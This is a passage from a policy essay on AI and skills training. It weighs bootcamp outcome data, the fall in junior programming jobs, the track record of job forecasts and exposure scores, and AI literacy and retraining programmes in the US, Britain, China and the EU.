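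The government had expected three-quarters of learners to reach such an outcome. In 2022–23 only 37 per cent did, as Mellor reported in *Bootcamp ‘outcomes’ remained elusive in 2022-23, new figures show*, and the rate rose to 47 per cent the following year. The figures for 2023–24 in the Department for Education's *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes* show how far digital courses, the largest group, lagged behind the others:

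| Subject | Starts | Finished the course | Positive outcome, share of all starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | 24,200 | 65 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Retail and commercial, including lorry driving | 11,200 | 70 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Engineering and manufacturing | 8,620 | 78 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Construction | 6,820 | 83 per cent | 69 per cent |

Among people who finished a digital course, the outcome rate was 47 per cent, so counting completers instead of starters would have made the same courses look 50 per cent better. These rates don't quite measure the courses' effect, because learners differ between subjects. Learners whose employers paid part of the fee had outcome rates 40 percentage points higher than the rest, and many of them only had to gain new duties in a job they already held to count as a positive outcome.

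An official evaluation of the 2022–23 courses compared learners with unsuccessful applicants to try to allow for job changes that would have happened anyway. FE Week reported that 60 per cent of the learners who answered the evaluation's survey had changed job title since the course, against 33 per cent of 289 unsuccessful applicants. The course probably caused only part of this gap, because providers tend to accept the applicants who seem most likely to do well. More than half of learners already had a higher education qualification, according to the Learning and Work Institute, and such people often find new jobs without help.

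### The job market since 2022

The market for new programmers has weakened a great deal since its peak. *AI is gutting the next generation of talent* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August 2025 that technology openings for new graduates had already halved. A year later, Fortune (2026) found that hiring of entry-level software developers had cooled and that students were adding minors in AI to other subjects. *From bootcamp to bust* (Reuters, 2025) reported a sharp fall in job placements at Codesmith, a bootcamp that publishes its results. Among part-time students from the second half of 2021, 83 per cent had found full-time technical jobs within six months, compared with 37 per cent of those from 2023.

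Students have responded by moving away from computing. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62 per cent of the university computing departments that replied had fewer undergraduates than a year before. Most students who graduated in computing in 2026 had chosen the subject in 2022, when the job market was at its peak.

At Carnegie Mellon University, one of the strongest American computer science schools, five companies led by Meta, Google and Amazon hired about half of the 2022 graduates who went straight to work. In 2025 the largest employers hired less than 32 per cent, though nearly all graduates still found a job or continued studying within six months. The typical starting salary was $140,000, about the same as in 2022 after inflation. The number of employers hiring from the school, including those that hired graduate students, rose from 267 to 367. For these students,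 the bust has mostly meant working for less well-known employers. Students from less selective universities, with fewer contacts, may well have done worse.

Nationally, young people with bachelor's degrees now have a higher unemployment rate than the overall workforce, for the first time in decades. But computer science graduates are still doing better than those in most other subjects, according to a preliminary analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies education and jobs. Its president, Matt Sigelman, told the Inquirer that the belief that these graduates are doomed is "very much exaggerated".

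### Did AI cause the fall?

The downturn in software hiring began before AI could do much programming, although Reuters blamed AI for the bootcamps' decline in 2025 and Southern New Hampshire University gave it as one of its reasons for closing Kenzie Academy in 2023. Software vacancies peaked in early 2022 and were already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent by the middle of 2023. Technology companies, which had hired heavily while interest rates were low, cut about 263,000 jobs in 2023. Fast Company Middle East attributed the difficulties of that year's bootcamp graduates partly to rising interest rates and fear of a recession, alongside AI. Because of the layoffs, beginners had fewer openings to apply for and were competing with experienced engineers.

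There were also many more beginners. American universities awarded about 113,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2023, up from about 51,000 in 2013. Launch Academy, which stopped teaching in May 2024, blamed a saturated market, not AI. Sigelman calls the wider problem a "graduate glut", because most of the new jobs are in fields such as health care and warehousing that may not need a degree.

Interest rates, over-hiring and a glut can explain why the market turned in 2022, but they explain less well why young programmers have fared so much worse than older ones for so long. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published the analysis that the Inquirer's reporters call influential. Using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from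 its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. The same split appeared in other occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as customer service. They also compared workers within the same company, to rule out causes that affected the whole firm. Employment of the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had still fallen 13 per cent relative to that of the youngest workers in the least exposed.

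That comparison accounts for firms that cut all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, but not fully for firms that respond by cutting beginners first, which is common because beginners need training before they are productive. The timing also casts some doubt on the AI explanation, since the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised work around it. A 2025 Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard covered 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development. It found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent two years after the chatbots arrived. However, it measured average effects in a country with a different labour market, and mostly before AI systems could carry out long programming tasks on their own.

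On this evidence, AI did not start the downturn in junior programming jobs but has probably prolonged it. It may account for much more of the weakness in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, because the tools had greatly improved and layoffs had slowed. It can also reduce hiring before it replaces any work, if employers expect to need fewer people. The next rise in demand for software would be a useful test. If companies then hire experienced engineers but not beginners, cheap money and over-hiring cannot be the reason.

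### Does learning to program still pay?

The Carnegie Mellon salaries and the Burning Glass comparison suggest that a computing degree is still better than most alternatives, even after the fall. LinkedIn's head of economics for the Americas told the Inquirer that retailers, hospitals and other employers outside the technology industry now want people who can analyse data or use AI. In a November 2024 article on the fading promise of bootcamps, the New York Times advised readers to keep learning for now. But a few months' study no longer makes a good job nearly certain. In Reuters' 2017 article, a student who had spent $25,000 on two courses and needed six months to find work was already warning others not to borrow for such training.

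Short courses have another advantage when demand falls. When the market turned, a bootcamp student had lost some months and perhaps $14,000, while someone in the second year of a degree had two more years to go. Bootcamps also stop producing graduates soon after demand falls, because they run out of money, whereas universities keep awarding degrees to the students they admitted during the boom. But the schools best placed to retrain people may be gone by the time demand returns.

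A government that pays for short courses can change direction nearly as fast. In spring 2025 the English government extended only the construction contracts in its national Skills Bootcamps scheme, with £100 million for 35,000 learners, and let the digital contracts lapse (Mellor, *Only builder bootcamps extended as scheme dismantled*). Local authorities could still commission digital courses from their own grants, but a year later those grants fell by 55 per cent, from £251 million to £112 million (Mellor, 2026, *Regions face a downhill march in bootcamp funding*). The Department for Work and Pensions, which now runs the scheme, replied that the earlier grants were maximum amounts that areas rarely spent in full, and that its overall budget for the courses had risen from £146 million to £166 million.

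## Can anyone tell in advance which human skills a technology will need?

House's figure of 675,000 was a bad estimate of the number of missing graduates. A government that trains people for work with a new technology also has to guess which work the technology will leave to people and which new work it will create. Forecasters have tried several methods, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

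### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) gives the example of tax preparers, who collect documents, calculate taxable income, enter data, check the return and talk to the client. If software calculates well but handles clients badly, it replaces people in calculation and makes their time with clients more valuable, because a preparer who no longer does the sums can serve more clients. The software may also create tasks, such as checking its work.

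A job's exposure to a technology is the share of its tasks that the technology could do or greatly speed up. Exposure does not predict whether employers will want more people or fewer, which depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

Suppose a translator needs 20 hours to translate a manual and charges $30 an hour, so a manual costs $600. Customers order 1,000 manuals a year, which gives translators 20,000 hours of work. Software then takes over the first draft, which is half the work, for $60 a manual. The translator now spends 10 hours on each manual, and the price drops to $360. Translators will have as much work as before only if customers order 2,000 manuals a year.

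If each 1 per cent fall in price brings in about 1.5 per cent more orders, customers order about 2,150 manuals, and translators work 21,500 hours, which is 8 per cent more than before. If it brings in only 0.5 per cent more, customers order about 1,290, and the work shrinks by more than a third, to 12,900 hours. In general,

new hours ÷ old hours = (1 − s) × (old price ÷ new price)^e

where s is the share of the work that the software takes over and e is the percentage rise in orders for each 1 per cent fall in price. With these prices, employment rises if e is above about 1.36. The translators' exposure is 50 per cent in both cases.

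An article by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes real cases of this kind. Automated financial advice is cheap enough for people who could never afford a human adviser, so it may widen the market without taking much work from advisers. Partly automated warehouses need fewer workers each, but they may lower prices and increase online shopping enough to raise the total number of warehouse workers. That increase can reverse once online shopping stops growing, because further automation then reduces the number of jobs.

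To estimate how many translators to train, a forecaster has to predict what the software will do, what it will cost, how customers will respond and what new tasks will appear. Most of the famous forecasts covered only what the technology would do.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he acknowledged that it might take ten years but said there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

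Gans separates Hinton's prediction about one task, reading scans, from his advice. The advice was sound only if software that could read scans would also reduce hospitals' need for radiologists, and would do so by the time new trainees qualified.

Hospitals have wanted more radiologists. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Fortune's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). High pay alone does not prove a shortage, but CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that Indeed listed more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of radiologists to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations. Radiologists told CNN that doctors were ordering more scans and that the population was ageing, trends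 that have little to do with how well software reads an image.

A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that some centres had months-long backlogs, and that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. These choices may not have reduced the number of radiologists much, because American hospitals offer a limited number of training posts and other applicants probably took most of the ones these people would have filled.

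Eight years after Hinton's talk, the same doctor also wrote that deep learning could not do what a radiologist does. AI has improved a great deal since then, and radiologists may still lose work in the 2030s. But a doctor who chose radiology in 2016 would have started work in the early 2020s, and so far would have had no trouble finding a job.

### The 47 per cent estimate

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Researchers soon used their figures to estimate job losses in many other countries, and by August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations.

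Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstruct how Frey and Osborne reached the figure. Machine learning experts at an Oxford workshop looked at descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled 37 as fully automatable. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model that linked these labels to nine characteristics they thought would make a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as at high risk.

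Each step of Frey and Osborne's method had problems. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although these workers interview staff and advise on financial systems. The model gave higher automation probabilities to jobs that need more manual dexterity, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne had argued. The share of workers at high risk also depended heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it as 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9.

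Coelli and Borland then compared Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities with what happened to American jobs between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the others. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to more than two million. Occupations with higher probabilities tended to grow more slowly, but this link mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland accounted for an older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent, and the other broad groups by 11 or 12 per cent. Knowing only whether a job was routine would have predicted its growth about as well as Frey and Osborne's probabilities did.

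The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar check up to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its loss of jobs (ITIF, 2022). Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, had grown by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. The foundation has long argued against alarm over automation, but anyone can check these figures against official data.

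The main defence of Frey and Osborne's estimate is that it was never a forecast. Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* explains that it measured how exposed jobs were, not how many would disappear or how quickly. Frey and Osborne said this in the original paper, but they also wrote there that high-probability occupations were likely to be replaced "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to take the figure as a forecast. If the estimate measures only exposure, as its defenders say, a government cannot use it to decide whom to train.

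Losing even roughly 47 per cent of jobs in 20 years was unlikely, because the average occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter in each decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of the jobs, had declined that fast between 1999 and 2018.

### The official projections

The bureau has published outlooks for individual occupations for about 80 years, and it also checks them afterwards, which few forecasters do. Its article on automation follows 27 occupations that well-known writers had used as examples of jobs under threat. These are some of its projections for 2008 to 2018, alongside the results:

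| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9 per cent | −41.3 per cent |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 per cent | −50.9 per cent |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8 per cent | +27.5 per cent |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 per cent | +49.4 per cent |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7 per cent | +32.0 per cent |
| Personal financial advisers | +30.1 per cent | +30.4 per cent |
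| All the listed occupations together | +7.8 per cent | +7.5 per cent |

The projected total was almost exactly right because the errors for individual occupations cancelled out. Some of those errors were very large, although part of the fall in the number of programmers probably reflects employers hiring people as "software developers", which official statistics count separately. Machine translation already existed in 2008, yet the number of interpreters and translators grew more than twice as fast as the bureau had projected.

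BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 found that the bureau was right 86 per cent of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or decline. Most occupations grow in most decades, and 18 of the 22 major groups grew in this one, so predicting growth for every group would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. The bureau also projected that the average occupation would grow by 6.5 per cent, but it grew by 12.9 per cent, a gap the review attributes to the recovery from one recession and the expansion after the pandemic.

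The review compares the bureau's projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its current share of all jobs. The bureau beat this forecast for 475 of 820 detailed occupations, and its total error was about 7 per cent smaller, a modest improvement given how much careful research went into the projections. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) had already concluded that the bureau projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

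The economist Maxim Massenkoff recently quantified the whole series of outlooks and tested them. According to the summary of his paper in Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), occupations that the bureau expected to grow strongly did grow more than the rest, but simply extending the previous decade's trend would have predicted growth nearly as well. Jobs have usually disappeared over decades, so recent growth has been a fair guide to the near future. The bureau's reasoning about technology was sometimes very good and sometimes not. In 1974 it expected large shopping centres to reduce truck drivers' deliveries, and in 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of pilots.

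New occupations are the hardest to project, since they have no past trend to extend. The number of data scientists grew by 553 per cent, but the bureau had projected only 23 per cent (Heppner, 2025, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*). Heppner finds that the bureau often gets the direction right but has historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

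### How quickly technical skills lose value

A new occupation can also disappear before students can finish training for it. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies began to advertise for "prompt engineers", who would write instructions that got good results from AI models. Within about two years, half the length of a four-year degree, the title had largely gone out of use. The models had become better at following ordinary requests, and other employees had learned to write their own prompts.

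Employers stopped paying specialists to write prompts, but many people now do it as a small part of other jobs.

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray of Harvard University measured skill depreciation, the loss of a skill's value as the technology or the task changes, across the whole market for graduates. They compared the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online job advertisements between 2007 and 2019. They describe a career as a race between learning new skills on the job and losing the value of old ones. In occupations where the required skills change quickly, experience adds less to pay because some of it is with tools that employers no longer use.

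Graduates' earnings are consistent with this. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of the work, Deming and Noray (2018) found that graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start with a large pay advantage, which shrinks by more than half in their first decade of work. Many leave technical occupations during the same years.

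Skill depreciation is probably not the only reason for this. Other graduates may catch up as they are promoted, and some engineers leave to become managers. But the advertisements show that the skills employers wanted changed especially quickly in STEM jobs, which the other explanations would not account for. Governments tend to choose these subjects for their high starting salaries, which are a poor guide to what a skill will be worth in mid-career.

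### The demand for building workers

AI's largest measurable effect on hiring in the United States so far has been in construction, although most forecasts about AI and jobs concerned office work. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that employment in construction tied to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the general trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Six months earlier, their estimate was 212,000. Over roughly the same period, from May 2023 to October 2026, they counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

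The two figures are not directly comparable. The layoff count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But other data also suggest that building work is adding jobs. In November 2026 the country lost 6,000 jobs overall, while specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, such as electrical and plumbing firms, added 8,800. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found that nearly all the net growth in construction and manufacturing jobs that year was in four industries connected to data centres, utilities and similar projects.

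Demand for building trades workers rose because companies had to build data centers to run AI, and their AI-related investment worldwide is more than $1 trillion this year. An exposure score could not have predicted this, because it measures only whether AI can do a job's tasks. Roofers, concrete finishers and drywall installers are among the ten occupations whose exposure rose least between 2023 and 2026 on Dominski and colleagues' measure, which would have suggested that AI would hardly affect the building trades.

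The same figures could easily become the basis of another training boom. The work on a data centre ends when the building is finished, and an apprentice electrician who starts now will qualify around 2030 or 2031. Whether companies will still be building at this rate by then depends on investment decisions that nobody has made yet. If they are not, an electrician can at least wire houses, factories and power stations.

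### How well exposure scores have predicted employment

Since 2023, most research on AI and jobs has relied on exposure scores for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by OpenAI researchers. The paper counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By this measure, 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half.

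*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers have since learned about such scores. The original paper used both people and a language model to rate the tasks. When another team had three newer models rate them, average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. The three models used by Dominski and colleagues also gave scores at different levels, but they ranked occupations in nearly the same order. These scores are therefore more reliable for comparing occupations than for estimating how many jobs are exposed.

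Exposure scores from different research groups often rank occupations differently. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and others which found that some scores are negatively correlated with one another and that none predicts an occupation's risk of unemployment well on its own. A combination of five did better, explaining about 30 per cent of the variation between occupations. The direction of the effect also varies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* cites a South Korean study in which occupations with higher exposure, on one measure, had more employment.

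Results have also changed as new data arrived. Dominski and Lee first compared employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with employment two years later, and reported that it had fallen in highly exposed occupations. In their update with Boes, which uses revised exposure scores and follows jobs from early 2023 to mid-2026, occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall.

For each increase of about 12 points in exposure on a 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8 per cent. Unemployment among young people who had worked in the more exposed occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. The same test on data from 2017 to 2022, before generative AI, showed no such pattern.

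However, most of the decline was among office clerks and customer service workers, and it was concentrated among young people without degrees. Programmers and software developers had some of the largest increases in exposure but contributed little to the decline, although payroll records show a drop in junior programming jobs. Even a correct ranking of occupations by exposure would have directed help to the wrong ones.

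Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to improve on the 2023 scores by counting only tasks for which people already use Claude at work. For every 10 points of this "observed exposure", the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. This link is weak and compares one forecast with another, though the 2023 scores show no link with the projections at all. In data on actual employment, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Young people were about 14 per cent less likely to be hired into exposed occupations than in 2022, but this result was only just statistically significant.

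*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT (2026)* finds that the weakness in exposed occupations, like that in software jobs, began early in 2022, so AI probably did not cause all of it. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for how common remote work was in each occupation, their estimate for young workers shrank by up to half. The exposure scores have been much better at predicting who uses AI. Across 141 occupations, the 2023 scores had a 0.73 correlation with the share of workers who use AI at work.

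### What forecasters can get right

Changes in employment are easier to predict for broad groups of jobs than for single occupations, and their direction is easier to predict than their size. Routine office work was growing more slowly than other work long before ChatGPT, and the recent losses among young clerical workers continue that trend. A government could reasonably expect the trend to last for the next few years, but it could not have predicted from the same evidence that companies would need several hundred thousand more building workers.

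General skills are a safer basis for training than specific ones. Someone trained for a single occupation depends on one projection in the bureau's table, which may be wrong by 40 percentage points. Someone who writes well, understands statistics or can manage people could work in many of the listed occupations, so the errors partly cancel, as they did in the total. This protection fails if one technology changes all the jobs that use a skill at once, as AI might do with routine writing.

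Forecasts that extend past trends also depend on jobs continuing to disappear slowly. Dominski and colleagues' estimates for young workers give some reason to doubt that they will. For each 12 points of exposure, the decline was 3 to 5 per cent in three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8 per cent in those ending in 2026.

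## What are governments paying for in the name of AI skills, and does such training work?

Governments began to pay for AI skills on a large scale in 2025, although nobody could reliably forecast which skills AI would make more valuable. That June, *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, advised policymakers to set numerical estimates aside for now because AI was changing so quickly that forecasts would soon be out of date. Most of the new programmes teach people to use AI tools, on the assumption that nearly every job will involve them. Others retrain people who have lost their jobs, often for work that has little to do with AI.

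### The "Sputnik moment" of 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a free, downloadable AI model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as the best model OpenAI was then selling. Six days later Marc Andreessen, an American investor whose firm owns shares in many AI companies, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, which makes the chips for most AI systems, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call" for American industry. The *National Journal* had already used the Sputnik comparison in 2005, and President Obama had declared "our generation's Sputnik moment" in 2011.

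Much of the alarm came from newspaper reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. The figure covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's researchers had written that it left out their earlier research and experiments, but most people who repeated the number dropped this warning, as officials in the 1950s had dropped the warnings about Soviet graduates. In 2025, though, outsiders could at least test the model themselves.

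Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China, so the United States could not assume that the best Chinese researchers would pass through its universities. That finding concerned a couple of hundred specialists. It might justify spending more on doctoral programmes, but it is a weak reason to teach every schoolchild to use AI. A ten-year-old who started AI lessons in 2025 and went on to a doctorate would begin research in the early 2040s.

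### What the United States has paid for

President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, on 23 April 2025. He set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils and teachers, and asked agencies to find companies and universities to help write AI lessons for schools. He also directed the Secretary of Education to favour AI when awarding existing teacher-training grants, and the Secretary of Labor to expand apprenticeships in AI-related occupations.

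Trump's stated reason was that the United States should remain "a global leader in this technological revolution". This is a shortage in the sense of a social goal, and the goal is vague. The order contains no estimate of how many people need which skills, and it left the Secretary of Labor to set the goals for apprenticeships. It provided no new money, and agencies were to use existing funds and whatever companies would contribute. AI companies also stand to gain, since pupils who learn on their products may keep using them.

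The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the plan prioritizes AI skills in existing education and training funding, promises quick retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and sets up a research hub to study AI's effect on work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Trump's Plan for AI*, found that the workforce proposals focused mainly on AI literacy and monitoring.

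The Labor Department has done most of the work since. In August 2025 it encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published an 11-page AI Literacy Framework. Both are voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026). The framework covers how AI works, what people can use it for, and how to instruct it, check its output and use it responsibly.

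In March 2026 the US Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free course that teaches these five topics by text message. The course, developed with the education technology company Arist, takes ten minutes a day for a week. Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) reports that officials designed it for people who "may be a little fearful of or unsure about AI", and that politicians wanted to calm voters. About three-quarters of adults in surveys fear that AI will lead to job losses, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Reassuring people is a reasonable aim, but it is not the same as teaching them a skill that employers lack.

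### Grants for laid-off workers

The Labor Department's largest new spending on retraining in the name of AI is a set of grants to help laid-off workers find new jobs quickly. The department offered about $50 million in June 2026 and awarded $95.5 million in October to 20 projects in 17 states (US Department of Labor, 2026). Applicants for this kind of grant usually have to document a mass layoff or similar event. This time they did not have to, because the department's grant terms counted the "broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI" as the qualifying event.

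But AI has little to do with what the grants pay for. Participants need not have lost their jobs because of AI or find new ones that involve it, and projects can leave out AI skills, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The intended jobs are in manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction, which the administration was already trying to expand. Supporters of federal aid to education similarly used Sputnik to promote a policy they already favored. The grants may still be worthwhile, since the student loans of 1958 were probably the best part of the National Defense Education Act.

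The terms are more careful than those of many earlier programmes. Projects should start helping people within 30 days of a job loss and place them in work, or in paid training with an employer, within six months. States use their own labour market data to choose the target occupations.

Some of the money goes directly to employers. In October 2026 Wisconsin gave 82 employers $6.6 million in federal funds to train 3,823 workers in advanced manufacturing and AI, or about $1,700 a worker (Office of Governor Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers, DWD Announce $6.6 Million in New Grants*, 2026). The recipients include an ice cream manufacturer and a precision machining firm. An employer knows better than a ministry what its staff need to learn, and has jobs for them afterwards. But the state may end up paying for training that the employer would have provided anyway.

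### Who measures the need, and how much money there is

The research hub that the action plan promised is now the Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub. It combines public statistics with data from 41 founding partners, most of them companies. Some, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, sell AI or the chips for it, and others, such as Pearson, sell training. None of the partners is a trade union. Companies' data could be useful because payroll records and job advertisements show changes sooner than official surveys. But many partners would gain if the department concluded that workers needed more AI tools or courses. The National Science Foundation's statisticians objected to a similar conflict of interest in 1991. The department could reduce the risk of bias by publishing the data so that outsiders can check its conclusions.

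Federal spending on training does not match the talk of a race. Congress provided about $2.9 billion for the main federal training grants in 2026, including $1.096 billion for workers who have lost their jobs (Michigan Works! Southwest's *FY27 Labor-HHS Appropriations*). For 2027 the president asked Congress to merge a dozen programmes into one grant of $3.425 billion, $1.2 billion less than they receive now. Congress had rejected the same merger a year earlier (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027*). In June 2026 a House subcommittee proposed cutting the main training grants by 62 per cent and abolishing the one for adults (Ravnitzky-Silberglied's *FY27 House Labor-HHS-Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts*). The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more of this spending, estimates that the real value of the Labor Department's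 training programmes had already fallen by nearly half in 25 years.

The $95.5 million for laid-off workers is less than a twentieth of the National Defense Education Act's average annual cost in 2011 dollars, and adjusting for inflation since then would make the share even smaller. So far, the United States meets only part of the definition of an education panic, because it has the alarm but not the rapid expansion of training.

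### Britain, China and the European Union

Other governments have set larger targets, at least on paper.

| Programme | Target | Skill it assumes will matter | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's free AI courses for workers (2025) | 10 million workers by 2030, up from an original 7.5 million | Using AI tools at work | Government and technology companies |
| Britain's TechFirst (2025) | A million secondary school pupils | Digital and AI skills | £187 million of public money |
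| Chinese AI lessons (2025) | At least eight hours a year for every pupil in Beijing; basic AI education in all schools by 2030 | Understanding and using AI | Public school budgets |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2025) | A "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff | Safe use of the AI systems at work | Employers |
| EU Digital Decade (2022) | 20 million computing specialists by 2030 | Professional computing skills | Mostly national governments |

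Britain aims to train ten million workers, almost a third of its workforce. Companies such as Google and Microsoft joined the government in setting up the programme, and they supply some of the courses, which also introduce workers to their products. The target is based on the number of people trained, but England's digital Skills Bootcamps showed that many people can finish a course without getting a better job.

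The best-known recent case for more British spending is also based on potential economic gains rather than unfilled jobs. In *Building an AI-ready workforce* (2026), written with the Rigby Foundation, the Learning and Work Institute estimates that AI could raise productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035, but that the workforce lacks the skills needed. The institute's survey suggests that the employer matters at least as much as the worker. A quarter of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11 per cent of small ones, and 26 per cent of small organisations do not use it at all. A bookkeeper who takes a free course and goes back to a firm with no AI tools has nothing to practise on. The institute therefore asks the government to help employers as well, through better information, incentives to pay for training and stronger management skills.

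China's best-known AI teaching requirement is a local one in Beijing, where schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since September 2025. Hangzhou has a similar rule. Over twelve years of school, eight hours a year adds up to 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time study. The education ministry's 2025 guidelines ask younger pupils to get to know the technology and older ones to build projects with it, and they forbid primary pupils to use open-ended text and image generators on their own. The government had decided that AI was a national priority, so it didn't need a jobs forecast to set these hours. Chinese AI companies will also gain from a generation used to the technology. Lessons on this scale need many teachers, and the supply of teachers was the weak point when England made computing compulsory.

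The European Union places a legal duty on employers instead of funding training. Since February 2025, companies that supply or use AI systems have had to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff understand those systems well enough. The level required depends on what staff already know and where the company uses the system, so a bank that uses AI to assess loans needs to teach more than a shop that uses it to write advertisements. Employers decide what training is needed and pay for it. In November 2025, after companies complained about the burden, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a request that governments encourage AI literacy.

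The EU's target of 20 million computing specialists is closer to an old manpower plan. European politicians set it before ChatGPT appeared and before hiring of young programmers fell. The EU had a little over 10 million such specialists in 2024, so it would have to nearly double the number in six years. The politicians have not shown that employers would hire that many specialists.

### Does retraining raise earnings?

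It is hard to tell whether a course works by looking only at the people who took it. A machinist who earned $50,000, lost the job and found another at $48,000 after a course appears to have gained a lot compared with being unemployed, but might have found the same job without the course. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed more than 23 million records from programmes under the main federal training law, from 2017 to 2023. Participants' pay rose after the programmes, but possibly because they were recovering from an unusually bad period. They rarely moved into work that was harder to automate, and many went back to their old field. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, were the most successful.

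A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving out places by lottery and comparing winners with losers. The largest American trial of this kind tested the government's own services. Between 2011 and 2013 the research firm Mathematica assigned nearly 36,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first could use basic services such as job listings, the second could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for a course. Individual help raised people's earnings, but access to money for training did not raise them any further over the next 30 months.

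The courses may still have been useful. People without access to the training money often enrolled anyway and paid another way, so the groups differed less than the researchers intended. Thirty months is also fairly short for people who spent part of it in class. But the government was paying for the courses to raise earnings, so it had reason to expect better.

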